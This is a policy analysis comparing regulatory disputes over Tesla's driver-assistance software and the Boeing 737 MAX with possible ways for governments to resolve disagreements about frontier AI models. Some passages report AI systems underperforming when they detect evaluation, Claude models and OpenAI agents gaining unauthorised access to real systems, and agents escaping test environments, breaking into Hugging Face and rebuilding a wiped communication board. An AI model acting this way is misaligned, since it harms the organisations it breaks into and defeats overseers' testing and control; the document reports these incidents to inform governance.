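The RDW gave Tesla a provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of examination. That summer, after questions in the Dutch parliament, it described its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads and in extreme weather. They also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that test vehicles had driven in Europe with the software against data from recent Teslas without it. The RDW's own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

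This is much more than Italy was able to show for the 500X, but it has limits. The kilometres before approval came from test vehicles, whose drivers may pay more attention than customers do. The RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Dutch roads see roughly five deaths per billion kilometres driven, so an ordinary fleet would usually cover that distance without a death too. The figure is therefore reassuring evidence that failures are not frequent, but it provides little information about the risk of rare fatal ones.

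In April the RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By the summer it said only that the system was "at least as safe", which is all that Article 39 requires.

Other authorities receive the test results, but the public does not. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that the RDW says type-approval files contain commercially sensitive information, and that Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed. Popa also reports that a congressman has asked the US road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The RDW responds to such evidence by saying that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. That may be right, but outsiders can't check it without the file.

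### Who objected, and to what

Regulators in Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands itself raised concerns in emails that Reuters obtained through public records requests. Their concerns included speeding, icy roads and drivers' ability to get around the features that stop them using a phone, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026). The regulators also complained that Tesla was urging car owners to pressure them.

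Sweden had the firmest public objection. Tesla's software let drivers set how far the car could exceed the speed limit. On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's roads, wrote that automated systems should not systematically break speed limits. It recommended a vote against the software unless Tesla removed the feature, Claims Journal (2026) reported. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that casts Sweden's vote, was still working out its position in June, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*. By then Belgium, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval, and so had Denmark, despite its earlier doubts.

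France was concerned about speed and driver monitoring. It first said it would oppose the software in its existing form, then in September announced its own tests.

Tesla then changed the product. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the RDW approved a lower speed margin in November. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, drivers could previously set the car to go up to 75 km/h and can now set it to go up to 55 km/h. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) describes the other restrictions.

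| Concern | Change by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Driving above the speed limit | Maximum margin cut from 50 to 10 percent, and reset to zero each time the car starts |
| Inattentive drivers | Earlier warnings, and hands on the wheel above 130 km/h |
| A misleading name | "Full Self-Driving" replaced by "Tesla Assisted Driving" |
| Icy roads | None reported |

### The position in December 2026

About a dozen countries had accepted the Dutch approval by early December, most recently Italy. Most were small, so they added little towards the 65 percent population threshold. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so few combinations of countries could reach the threshold without them.

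The committee had discussed the software several times without voting. In October the committee set aside only 25 minutes for it, according to Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (2026). In late November the Commission moved the next meeting to 15 December (The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026)).

Germany's transport minister backed rapid EU-wide approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), although Germany had not accepted the Dutch approval for its own roads. On 4 December France said it would vote yes. It asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the software there (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*).

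These two votes made approval much more likely, but the text was not final. According to a Commission letter that Jakobi cites, all the parties involved still considered technical changes necessary. How Sweden would vote was not publicly known.

Article 39 is a little narrower than news reports that a rejection would end the national approvals, because the six months start only when the Commission formally adopts a refusal. If fewer than 15 countries backed the draft, the provisional approvals would probably survive until the Commission did so. Even after a refusal, cars built under a provisional approval could still go on sale in the countries that had accepted it. That rule makes sense for an engine part, but Article 39 does not specify what happens to software that Tesla can switch off remotely.

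The vote will also affect other manufacturers, because Article 40 obliges the Commission to propose changes to the UN rule if it authorises the software. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argues in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that an exemption for one company therefore becomes a major policy decision, which the committee makes behind closed doors. The group also wants independent investigations of crashes, as in aviation, because a software fault affects every car that runs the same version. The RDW told the group that after an incident in another country it would discuss the matter with that country's authorities (ETSC).

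### What tests could and could not settle

The Fiat dispute began because Germany could obtain a 500X and measure its exhaust without asking Italy or Fiat. France could also run its own tests on a Tesla. A national authority can similarly query a frontier model as an ordinary customer, but it would learn little about what the model can do without its safeguards. To find that out, it needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access, which in the EU belongs to the AI Office.

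Access did not settle the Fiat case, because the two countries had no agreed way to judge what happened after the twentieth minute. The car passed the official test, and Italy could keep pointing to that result. AI regulators have no official test for most dangerous capabilities. If one authority's experts spent a week trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack and another's spent three months, they could honestly reach opposite conclusions.

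Some of the objections to Tesla's software concerned its design rather than test results. Everyone agreed that the car could exceed the speed limit, since Tesla had designed it to do so. Sweden's roads authority thought this unacceptable, while the RDW had approved it, and more testing would not have changed either view. Tesla narrowed the disagreement by reducing the amount by which the car could exceed the limit to 10 percent.

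The power to decide mattered here too. The countries that accepted the software in the spring did so with the 50 percent margin. Tesla cut the margin only when it needed the votes of countries still holding out.

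## Authorities with no common arbiter: the Boeing 737 MAX and frontier AI

EU countries that disagree about Tesla's software can settle the matter by a vote, but no committee can outvote the United States, the EU or China on whether a product is safe. Aviation regulators have worked without a common arbiter for decades, and their best-known disagreement was over the Boeing 737 MAX. In March 2019 they disagreed for three days over whether the aircraft should fly, and then for years over when and on what terms it could return.

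### How one country accepts another's aircraft

The aviation authority of the country where an aircraft is designed examines the design and issues a type certificate. For Boeing, this is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Other authorities then validate the certificate by reviewing the features they consider new or especially important, accepting the FAA's findings on the rest and issuing their own approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates Boeing's certificates, and the FAA validates Airbus's, under an agreement between the EU and the United States that took effect in 2011.

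A German authority must accept a car that Italy approved, but EASA can refuse an American aircraft or add conditions. Under the 2011 agreement, disagreements between the two sides go to a joint board that acts only by consensus. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, can rule on disputes between states over the convention that governs air travel, but no state asked it to rule on the 737 MAX.

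### The groundings of March 2019

A 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. China's aviation authority grounded the country's nearly 100 MAXs the next morning. It considered it reason enough that both aircraft were almost new and had crashed shortly after take-off.

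The FAA told other authorities the same day that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. On 12 March Britain, Australia, Singapore and EASA suspended flights. EASA said it was too early to know the cause but that it couldn't rule out that the two crashes shared one. That evening the FAA's acting head said that its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after its experts saw satellite data suggesting that the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA followed a few hours later, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

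For most of those three days the authorities had much the same facts. They disagreed about how much evidence a regulator needs before it acts. The FAA wanted data linking the two crashes, while the others thought an unexplained resemblance justified a pause. The FAA's position became hard to maintain once most of the world's MAX fleet was grounded, although the agency said it reversed its decision because of new evidence.

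### The return to service

The authorities had grounded the aircraft within three days of one another. They cleared it over more than a year.

| Authority | Grounded | Cleared | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | New flight-control software, rewiring, revised procedures and simulator training |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | The American changes, plus a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning |
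| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | The American changes, the same way to silence the warning, and a temporary ban on using the autopilot for some high-precision landings |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Similar design changes and pilot training |

Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the 737 MAX until January 2023. China had said from the start that it wanted approved design changes, retrained pilots and clear findings about the accidents. Its relations with Washington were also poor, and outsiders can't tell how much of the extra delay was due to safety concerns.

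Without an arbiter, nobody could require China to decide sooner or the FAA to wait. American airlines could fly the aircraft within the United States ten weeks before European airlines could fly it within Europe. The gap was expensive for Boeing and some airlines, but it was tolerable because an aircraft is in one place at a time and each authority controls its own airspace.

### What reliance on the FAA had hidden

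In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, could activate repeatedly and did not appear in the pilots' manual.

Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, when it extended it from rare high-speed manoeuvres to low-speed flight. Some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not know about it. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, a long-standing practice that American law encouraged. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reported that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete function for evaluation. The FAA knew too little about the system to assess it independently.

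Authorities abroad had based their own approvals on the FAA's. Although several regulators had formally examined the aircraft, on MCAS they mostly relied on the FAA's assessment, which in turn relied on Boeing's. Their agreement before the crashes was therefore weak evidence of safety, since an error in Boeing's assessment would carry through to every later approval.

EASA changed its approach at once, and in April 2019 it set the FAA four conditions for the aircraft's return: EASA would approve Boeing's changes itself, delegating nothing to the FAA; it would carry out its own wider review of the design, beyond MCAS; the causes of both accidents had to be sufficiently understood; and pilots had to be properly trained. EASA's pilots made their own test flights in September 2020. Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency would be more deeply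 involved in American projects from then on.

EASA also wanted a third source of data on the angle of the nose, so that one faulty sensor could not mislead the crew. It did not insist on this before the aircraft returned to service, but Boeing agreed to develop one for a later version and then fit it to the others. In December 2022 the US Congress made that addition compulsory, along with a way to silence false stall warnings. EASA had no power over the FAA, but it helped to change the aircraft for American passengers too, because Boeing needed the European market. Britain could reshape Microsoft's purchase of Activision for much the same reason.

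### Who can test a frontier model

The rest of the world depends on American assessments of frontier models too, but no authority issues anything like a type certificate for these models. The main authorities differ in the information they can get about a model and in their power to act on it.

| Authority | Access to models | What it can do if it finds a danger |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release | Ask for changes, or restrict exports |
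| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, sometimes before release | Tell the developer and publish its findings |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access, mainly to models on the EU market | Request changes, restrict or recall the model, and have the developer fined |
| Most other countries | As customers, or through a partner | Restrict products at home |

The American arrangements date from an executive order of 2 June 2026. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because of his own doubts about the policy. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the testing framework that followed, which the White House reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Companies may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release, and in return the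 government must keep the information confidential and protect their intellectual property. These protections probably make companies more willing to take part, but they also make it less likely that a regulator in Ottawa or Brussels will see the results.

On 29 September six companies signed a separate accord with Trump. It too is voluntary, and it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and that the agreed standards include independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems.

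An audit of this kind examines how a company controls its work. It may never establish whether a particular model is dangerous, which is what a foreign regulator wants to know. The accord also gives other governments no role. As long as the accord stays voluntary, a company can legally reject an auditor's advice.

### British testing and the limits of access

Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience testing frontier models than most government testers. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

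Even so, Mehta points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) that government institutes often get more limited access to a model than the developer's own testers do. Differences in access can change the result. Suppose the British institute tested a model with its safeguards switched off and found that it attacked real computer systems, while another country's authority tested it as an ordinary customer and found nothing wrong. Both results could be accurate, and the two authorities would then have to argue about which conditions matter for the public, since users would normally face the safeguards but someone who stole the model might not.

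Equal access would not remove every such difference. Mehta cites research showing that frontier models can underperform when they detect that they are being evaluated. An authority whose test looked artificial might therefore get a more reassuring result than one whose test resembled ordinary use.

Unlike a crash test, a model test also risks affecting people outside the laboratory, possibly in another country. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

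Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A model can therefore harm a country whose regulators have never examined it and where nobody has offered it for sale.

### Whether authorities share their results

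The obvious channel is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched it under an earlier name in San Francisco in November 2024. In a first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. So authorities may report different results for the same model without really disagreeing about it. A common method would prevent some of these false disputes, but the network can't impose one or decide whose result is right.

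On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also want to exchange information about serious incidents more quickly. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

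The promise would help most with disputes about facts. Britain could publish what it found, Japan could repeat the test, and both could see where their methods differed. However, the declaration sets no date for the repository and leaves each signatory to judge what is sensitive. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would almost certainly stay secret, though that is the case in which two governments are most likely to need each other's evidence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak.

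Some countries are arranging access through a partner. Norway and Britain signed a statement of intent on 12 November under which Norway's national AI hub would work more closely with the British institute on testing models, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). The statement is non-binding, but the two governments hope to sign a more specific memorandum later. Such an arrangement gives a small country expertise at little cost. If many countries do the same, they will all depend on one institute's judgement, much as aviation authorities depended on the FAA's view of MCAS.

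A UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has begun to provide a common account of events. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, is about the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the findings. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, but they built a new one within days of evaluations restarting. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable systems. Governments that accept the account can spend less time arguing over what happened, but the panel can't tell OpenAI or any government what to do.

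### The differences on record

No two authorities appear to have published conflicting safety findings on one frontier model. The closest they have come to an open disagreement is the European Commission's complaint about the American export order of June 2026. The Commission objected to the remedy and to discrimination between countries, but it did not publish a competing assessment of how dangerous Anthropic's models were.

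In March 2019 the home authority for the 737 MAX was among the last to act, and other countries closed their airspace to it. In June 2026 the home government acted first, and its order left the models unavailable everywhere. Host countries can protect themselves from a lenient home authority by restricting a product, as China and EASA did, but they have no comparable defence against a strict one, because they can't order a company to supply a model that its own government forbids it to export.

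Restricting a model is also harder for a host than restricting an aircraft is for an aviation authority. The host can block a chatbot or order companies to stop using it, but people may reach the model through other products or from abroad. If the developer has published the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it. A domestic ban also does not protect people from an AI agent that attacks computers from another country.

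### The call by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president and prime minister published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

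The first list had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Within four days the number of countries had risen to 26, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

The proposed institution would monitor and convene. The call does not propose giving it the power to settle a disagreement between two governments about a model, or to stop a model. A meeting called when a model crosses a threshold could still be useful, because regulators would hear each other's evidence early. But in March 2019 the aviation authorities exchanged information constantly and still acted separately.

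The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. On 23 September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. China, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

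The United States objects to a body with authority over it, but it will apparently make specific arrangements with a rival, since the Center on International Cooperation also notes a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. It takes a similar position in aviation, where it accepts foreign reviews of Boeing's aircraft but has never given another authority a vote on the FAA's decisions.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

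Several proposals would go further than the Nordic call. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, is one of the best known. It proposes an international AI organisation that would certify countries whose AI regulation meets agreed standards. Each country's own regulator would supervise individual companies.

The organisation would decide which countries to certify, and other states would enforce its decisions through their own laws. They could ban imports of products that contain AI from an uncertified country and stop exporting AI chips to it. A country that failed certification would have to improve its regulation or lose that trade.

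Aviation already has something similar. The FAA rates other countries' safety oversight, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones until Mexico regained the higher rating in September 2023. The sanction worked because Mexican airlines needed the American market. Nobody downgraded the United States over the 737 MAX, despite the FAA's failures in certifying the aircraft.

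The same imbalance would weaken the proposal for AI. Suppose France considered an American model unsafe and the US government did not. The organisation could examine only whether American oversight met the standards in general, and its one serious penalty would be to withdraw certification from the whole country. Other states would then have to block most leading models and deny chips to the US, which designs most of those chips, and few would do that over one model. The proposal is better suited to the problem of developers moving to countries with hardly any rules.

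*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes a related body that would set standards for advanced models, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper acknowledges that standards may not keep up with the technology and that it isn't clear what would persuade states to join. Governments may fear that regulation will make them lose their lead over competitors. One incentive the paper suggests is giving members access to advanced AI that they could not build themselves.

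### An executive council led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty with much stronger powers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The 10<sup>24</sup> limit is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, would have been over the limit.

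An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They could admit others with significant power over AI development. Scher and colleagues would keep the council small so it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions, and inspectors would check large stocks of AI chips.

A fixed limit would avoid many of the disputes that regulators have over safety. Authorities would have to agree only on how much computing a planned model's training would use, which inspectors can measure, and not on whether the model was dangerous. But the limit would ban new frontier models, including harmless ones. A state that broke the rules would have to stop the training. If it refused, it could face sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on chips, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt the work.

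The council would be weakest if its two founders disagreed, because neither could outvote the other and no third party could make either give way. The agreement instead deals with the lack of trust by letting each country gather its own evidence about the other.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an executive council, but with 41 elected members. Any state in the convention can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless 31 council members vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the suspected state and a few allies can't block it. If a state persistently breaks the convention, the member states can suspend its rights, as they did with Syria's vote in 2021, and take grave cases to the UN Security Council. The weakness is political, because in more than 25 years no state has been willing to demand a challenge inspection, even though the rules favour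 the state that asks.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several reasons governments might refuse. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would bear large costs, and everyone would forgo some benefits of better AI. They also see some risk that the agreement would strengthen authoritarian power. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable, but they say the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Countries outside the council would have a further objection because two foreign governments would set the limits on their research.

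### Designs from bank supervision

Mehta proposes a system that borrows from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks' capital but leaves each country's supervisor to apply them. This arrangement is looser than the EU's supervisory colleges, whose members must try to reach joint decisions about a banking group. Mehta's system covers AI models that developers use internally, before or without a public release. A coordinator in each country would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures and pass them to specialists who could respond. The EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute would fill this role. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports and the department's AI testing centre would evaluate them.

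Coordinators would use common measures to decide how many precautions a model needs. One estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

*ECAR = C × A × R*

Here *C* is the computing used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning how many systems and people it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. A second measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, with less weight for testers who are less independent or have less access. In Mehta's provisional figures, an hour with full access counts as 1 and an hour through the public interface as 0.2, so if testers were equally independent, 1,000 hours through the public interface would count for less than 300 hours with full access.

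The first measure would leave some disagreements unresolved, but authorities would at least know which number they disagreed about. If two authorities agree that a model used 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has a reach of 0.5, but one rates its autonomy at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, the first authority will calculate twice as much risk as the second. The second measure would help authorities compare tests like the ones that Britain and less privileged countries can run.

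Each country's coordinator would decide for its own territory, and mutual recognition agreements and a shared report format would connect the coordinators. No global regulator would have authority over them, so a country whose view did not prevail elsewhere would not have to change anything, which makes this design easier to join than the others. The design would start as a voluntary pilot, and Mehta acknowledges that neither American body has the power to demand reports.

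States could still have reasons to hold back. A foreign government might hesitate to send details of a model's weaknesses to an American office whose main work is export control, especially after the order of June 2026. Mutual recognition also requires a country to rely on tests it did not supervise, which Germany came to regret doing with the Fiat 500X.

A Basel Committee finding against a member can have little effect. In December 2014, the committee's reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" with the common standard, partly because of a concession for loans to small businesses. The EU disagreed, faced no penalty and later extended that concession.

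## What the cases share and where they differ

A hypothetical disagreement makes the designs easier to compare. A developer releases a new general-purpose model on 1 March. Authority A tests it for a month and concludes that it gives serious help to people trying to break into computer networks. Authority B's tests find no such help. Authority A wants the developer to restrict access, while authority B wants no action. Each knows the other's position by 1 April. The two authorities are in different EU countries, except in the last design, where no shared law binds them.

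Of these mechanisms, only the request to the AI Office and the safeguard procedure are in the AI Act. The peer vote comes from data protection law, the referral from merger law and the college from banking law, so applying them here means imagining that lawmakers had extended them to AI models with the same deadlines.

### The invented dispute under each design

Authority A can ask the AI Office to act on the model. The AI Office can read A's findings and then run its own tests. Authority B has no formal part in the decision, although its country has a seat on the AI Board, which the AI Office must consult before an evaluation. A request about the model has no deadline. A request about the developer's own chatbot must receive a first answer within four months, but the decision that follows has no deadline either.

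The model stays on sale in the meantime unless the European Commission steps in. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It must also find, on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the AI Act.

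If authority A is right, the Commission would probably argue that the developer had failed to reduce a systemic risk. The developer might answer that an implementing act is supposed to settle procedural details and can't create such a drastic power, since Article 93 of the Act provides only for requests that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. No court appears to have considered the question yet.

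The safeguard procedure would be of little use to authority A. It covers AI systems, not models, so A would have to act against a product that another company had built on the model. The product would also have to break one of the Act's rules for AI systems, and helping with cyberattacks does not obviously break any such rule now in force. If A did find a breach, it could restrict the product at home, and if B objected, the dispute would go to the Commission.

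In a peer vote, much depends on where the developer has its European base. Suppose it is in authority B's country, which makes B the lead authority. B sees no danger, so it has little reason to hurry, and A can't formally object until B has produced a draft. The new time limits that McCann FitzGerald describes allow up to 27 months for an investigation. Objections take another four weeks, the vote up to two and a half months and B's final decision one month, so the process could lawfully take more than 31 months. In an emergency, A can act faster by imposing a ban of up to three months in its own country and asking the board for an urgent vote, which takes two weeks.

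Under a referral, authority A would pass the case to the Commission in the first few weeks. Settling who decides takes up to 40 working days, and a full merger review with every extension takes 160 more. Authority B could decline to join and keep its own power over the model, and the two countries might then still reach different decisions.

In a college, authorities A and B would have four months to agree. If either referred the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EBA would have one more month to decide. Without a common arbiter, A can restrict the model on the day it finishes its tests, while B can leave the model unrestricted indefinitely.

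| Design | Who decides | On whose evidence | What applies meanwhile | Longest lawful time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the AI Office | The Commission, through the AI Office | A's request and the AI Office's own tests | The model stays on sale unless the Commission orders an interim measure | No limit |
| Safeguard procedure (products only) | The Commission | A's evaluation, with comments from A and the company | A's restriction, in A's country only | About seven months from A's first order |
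| Peer vote | A board of national regulators | The lead authority's file | The model stays on sale, apart from emergency bans of up to three months | More than 31 months, or no limit for cases opened by 2 April 2027 |
| Referral | The Commission | The company's filing and the Commission's inquiries | A merger has to wait, but a model would already be on sale | About nine months, plus the time the company takes to file |
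| College with binding mediation | A and B together, or the EBA if they fail | Information from the home authority, and both sides' arguments | A and B defer their own decisions once the EBA has the case | Five months after the members receive the information |
| No arbiter | Each authority for its own country | Its own | A restricts the model and B does not | No common decision |

### Release dates and procedure times

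New versions of frontier models now arrive faster than most of these procedures can finish. Canada's banking regulator was warning banks about a Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a limited number of approved partners in June (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026), and by 10 September there was a version 5.1 (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026). On these dates, a new version appeared about every two to three months.

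At that pace, the AI Office's four-month answer about a chatbot could arrive a month after the next version, before any investigation had begun. A college could take five months, during which one new version, perhaps two, would appear. Two could appear during the safeguard procedure and three during a referral. If a peer vote took all the time allowed, the disputed model would be about ten versions old by the end. Only the emergency routes (a national restriction, an urgent vote of the regulators or an interim measure by the Commission) could reliably finish while the disputed version was still the newest.

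Getting access to a model can take longer than the time between releases. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had promised it, and at that point still had no access to version 5.1. ENISA depended on Anthropic's consent, but the Commission can now set a deadline for a developer to give access.

The AI Office's investigation of the laboratory incidents of summer 2026 also has no fixed time limit. Constantin reported that it was still under way in mid-October, and the Office appears to have published no decision by early December.

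A dispute about one version of a model can still matter after a new version is released. Version 5.1 can probably do most of what version 5 could, so authority A's finding may hold for both, and customers may keep using the older one. A fine also punishes past conduct. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office has five years to impose one for chatbots and other systems that it supervises. Delay does more damage to remedies meant to prevent harm, because attackers may have been using the model for months before a restriction takes effect.

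The opposite error is also possible, since authority B could be right about the March version and wrong about its successor. The Commission can reopen a closed case if a model's systemic risks change significantly, a power with no equivalent in merger law. But someone first has to notice the change, and reopening restarts an inquiry that has no deadline.

### Whether the decider can test the product

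The AI Office has stronger rights to test than any other decision-maker in these cases. Under the European Commission's rules, its access may extend to the model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of what the testers do. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months.

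It has few people to use these rights. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. They could probably examine one disputed model thoroughly, but they would struggle if several authorities sent requests about different models in the same month.

Authority A could ask the EU's scientific panel for help with its own tests of a product, but it would need the AI Office's approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether such a request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the panel's workload. If A wanted the panel's help to gather evidence for a dispute with the AI Office, the AI Office would still decide whether A could have it.

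In the other fields, the power to test varies widely. The Commission can now buy and test cars itself, and European pilots flew the 737 MAX before it returned to service. The European Data Protection Board works from the lead authority's file, and the EBA from what the parties submit. Both have sent cases back for more work when the file didn't contain enough evidence. A board of AI regulators without laboratories, faced with two contradictory test reports, would probably do the same and order authority B to test again, which would leave the question open for months.

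### What applies during the dispute

Whether a company can go ahead while regulators decide determines who gains from delay. Companies normally can't complete a large merger until the Commission approves it, so they have a strong reason to answer questions quickly. WhatsApp kept operating during the two years Ireland's regulator spent preparing a draft decision, so it had no comparable reason to hurry.

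Companies also made larger concessions when they lacked access to a market they wanted. OpenAI, Boeing and Tesla all did so, but the Fiat 500X stayed on sale throughout its dispute, which ended without a clear answer. DeepSeek is a counterexample, because it stayed out of Italy and apparently changed nothing. These are only a few cases, and the companies that made concessions had other reasons to do so.

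A mistaken restriction also does harm. If authority B is right, authority A has deprived its own companies of a useful tool, including those that would have used it to find and repair weaknesses in their networks. Data protection law limits this harm by ending an emergency ban after three months, and the safeguard procedure limits it through the Commission's review. The article that allows the Commission to keep a model off the market sets no maximum length for the measure, so a developer that disagreed would have to rely on the courts.

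### Whether the lead authority has reasons to be lenient

Critics in several of these cases, including those over Fiat and the 737 MAX, suspected the home authority of being too close to a local company. The reasons for any such closeness probably differed. A government may want to protect jobs, while a regulator may come to rely on a company's engineers because it has too few of its own.

It is hard to prove from results that home regulators are lenient. Ireland's regulator proposed a low fine for WhatsApp but later took X to court. In June 2026 the American government was far stricter with Anthropic's models than any foreign authority had been.

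The AI Office has less reason than Italy or Germany had to protect a local manufacturer, because most frontier developers are American. But it does have to consider access to their models. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for ENISA's access to Mythos 5, and ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express. An agency that obtains models by negotiation has a reason not to offend the companies that supply them. The AI Office can demand access, which weakens that reason but does not remove it, because a developer might respond to strict supervision by releasing its best models later in Europe.

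The authority that wants a restriction may be biased as well. If authority A's country has no AI developers, it would lose no jobs or tax revenue in the industry from a ban, and its government could look firm at little risk. Both authorities' conclusions would then suit their national interests, and an arbiter could learn nothing about the model from either country's interests.

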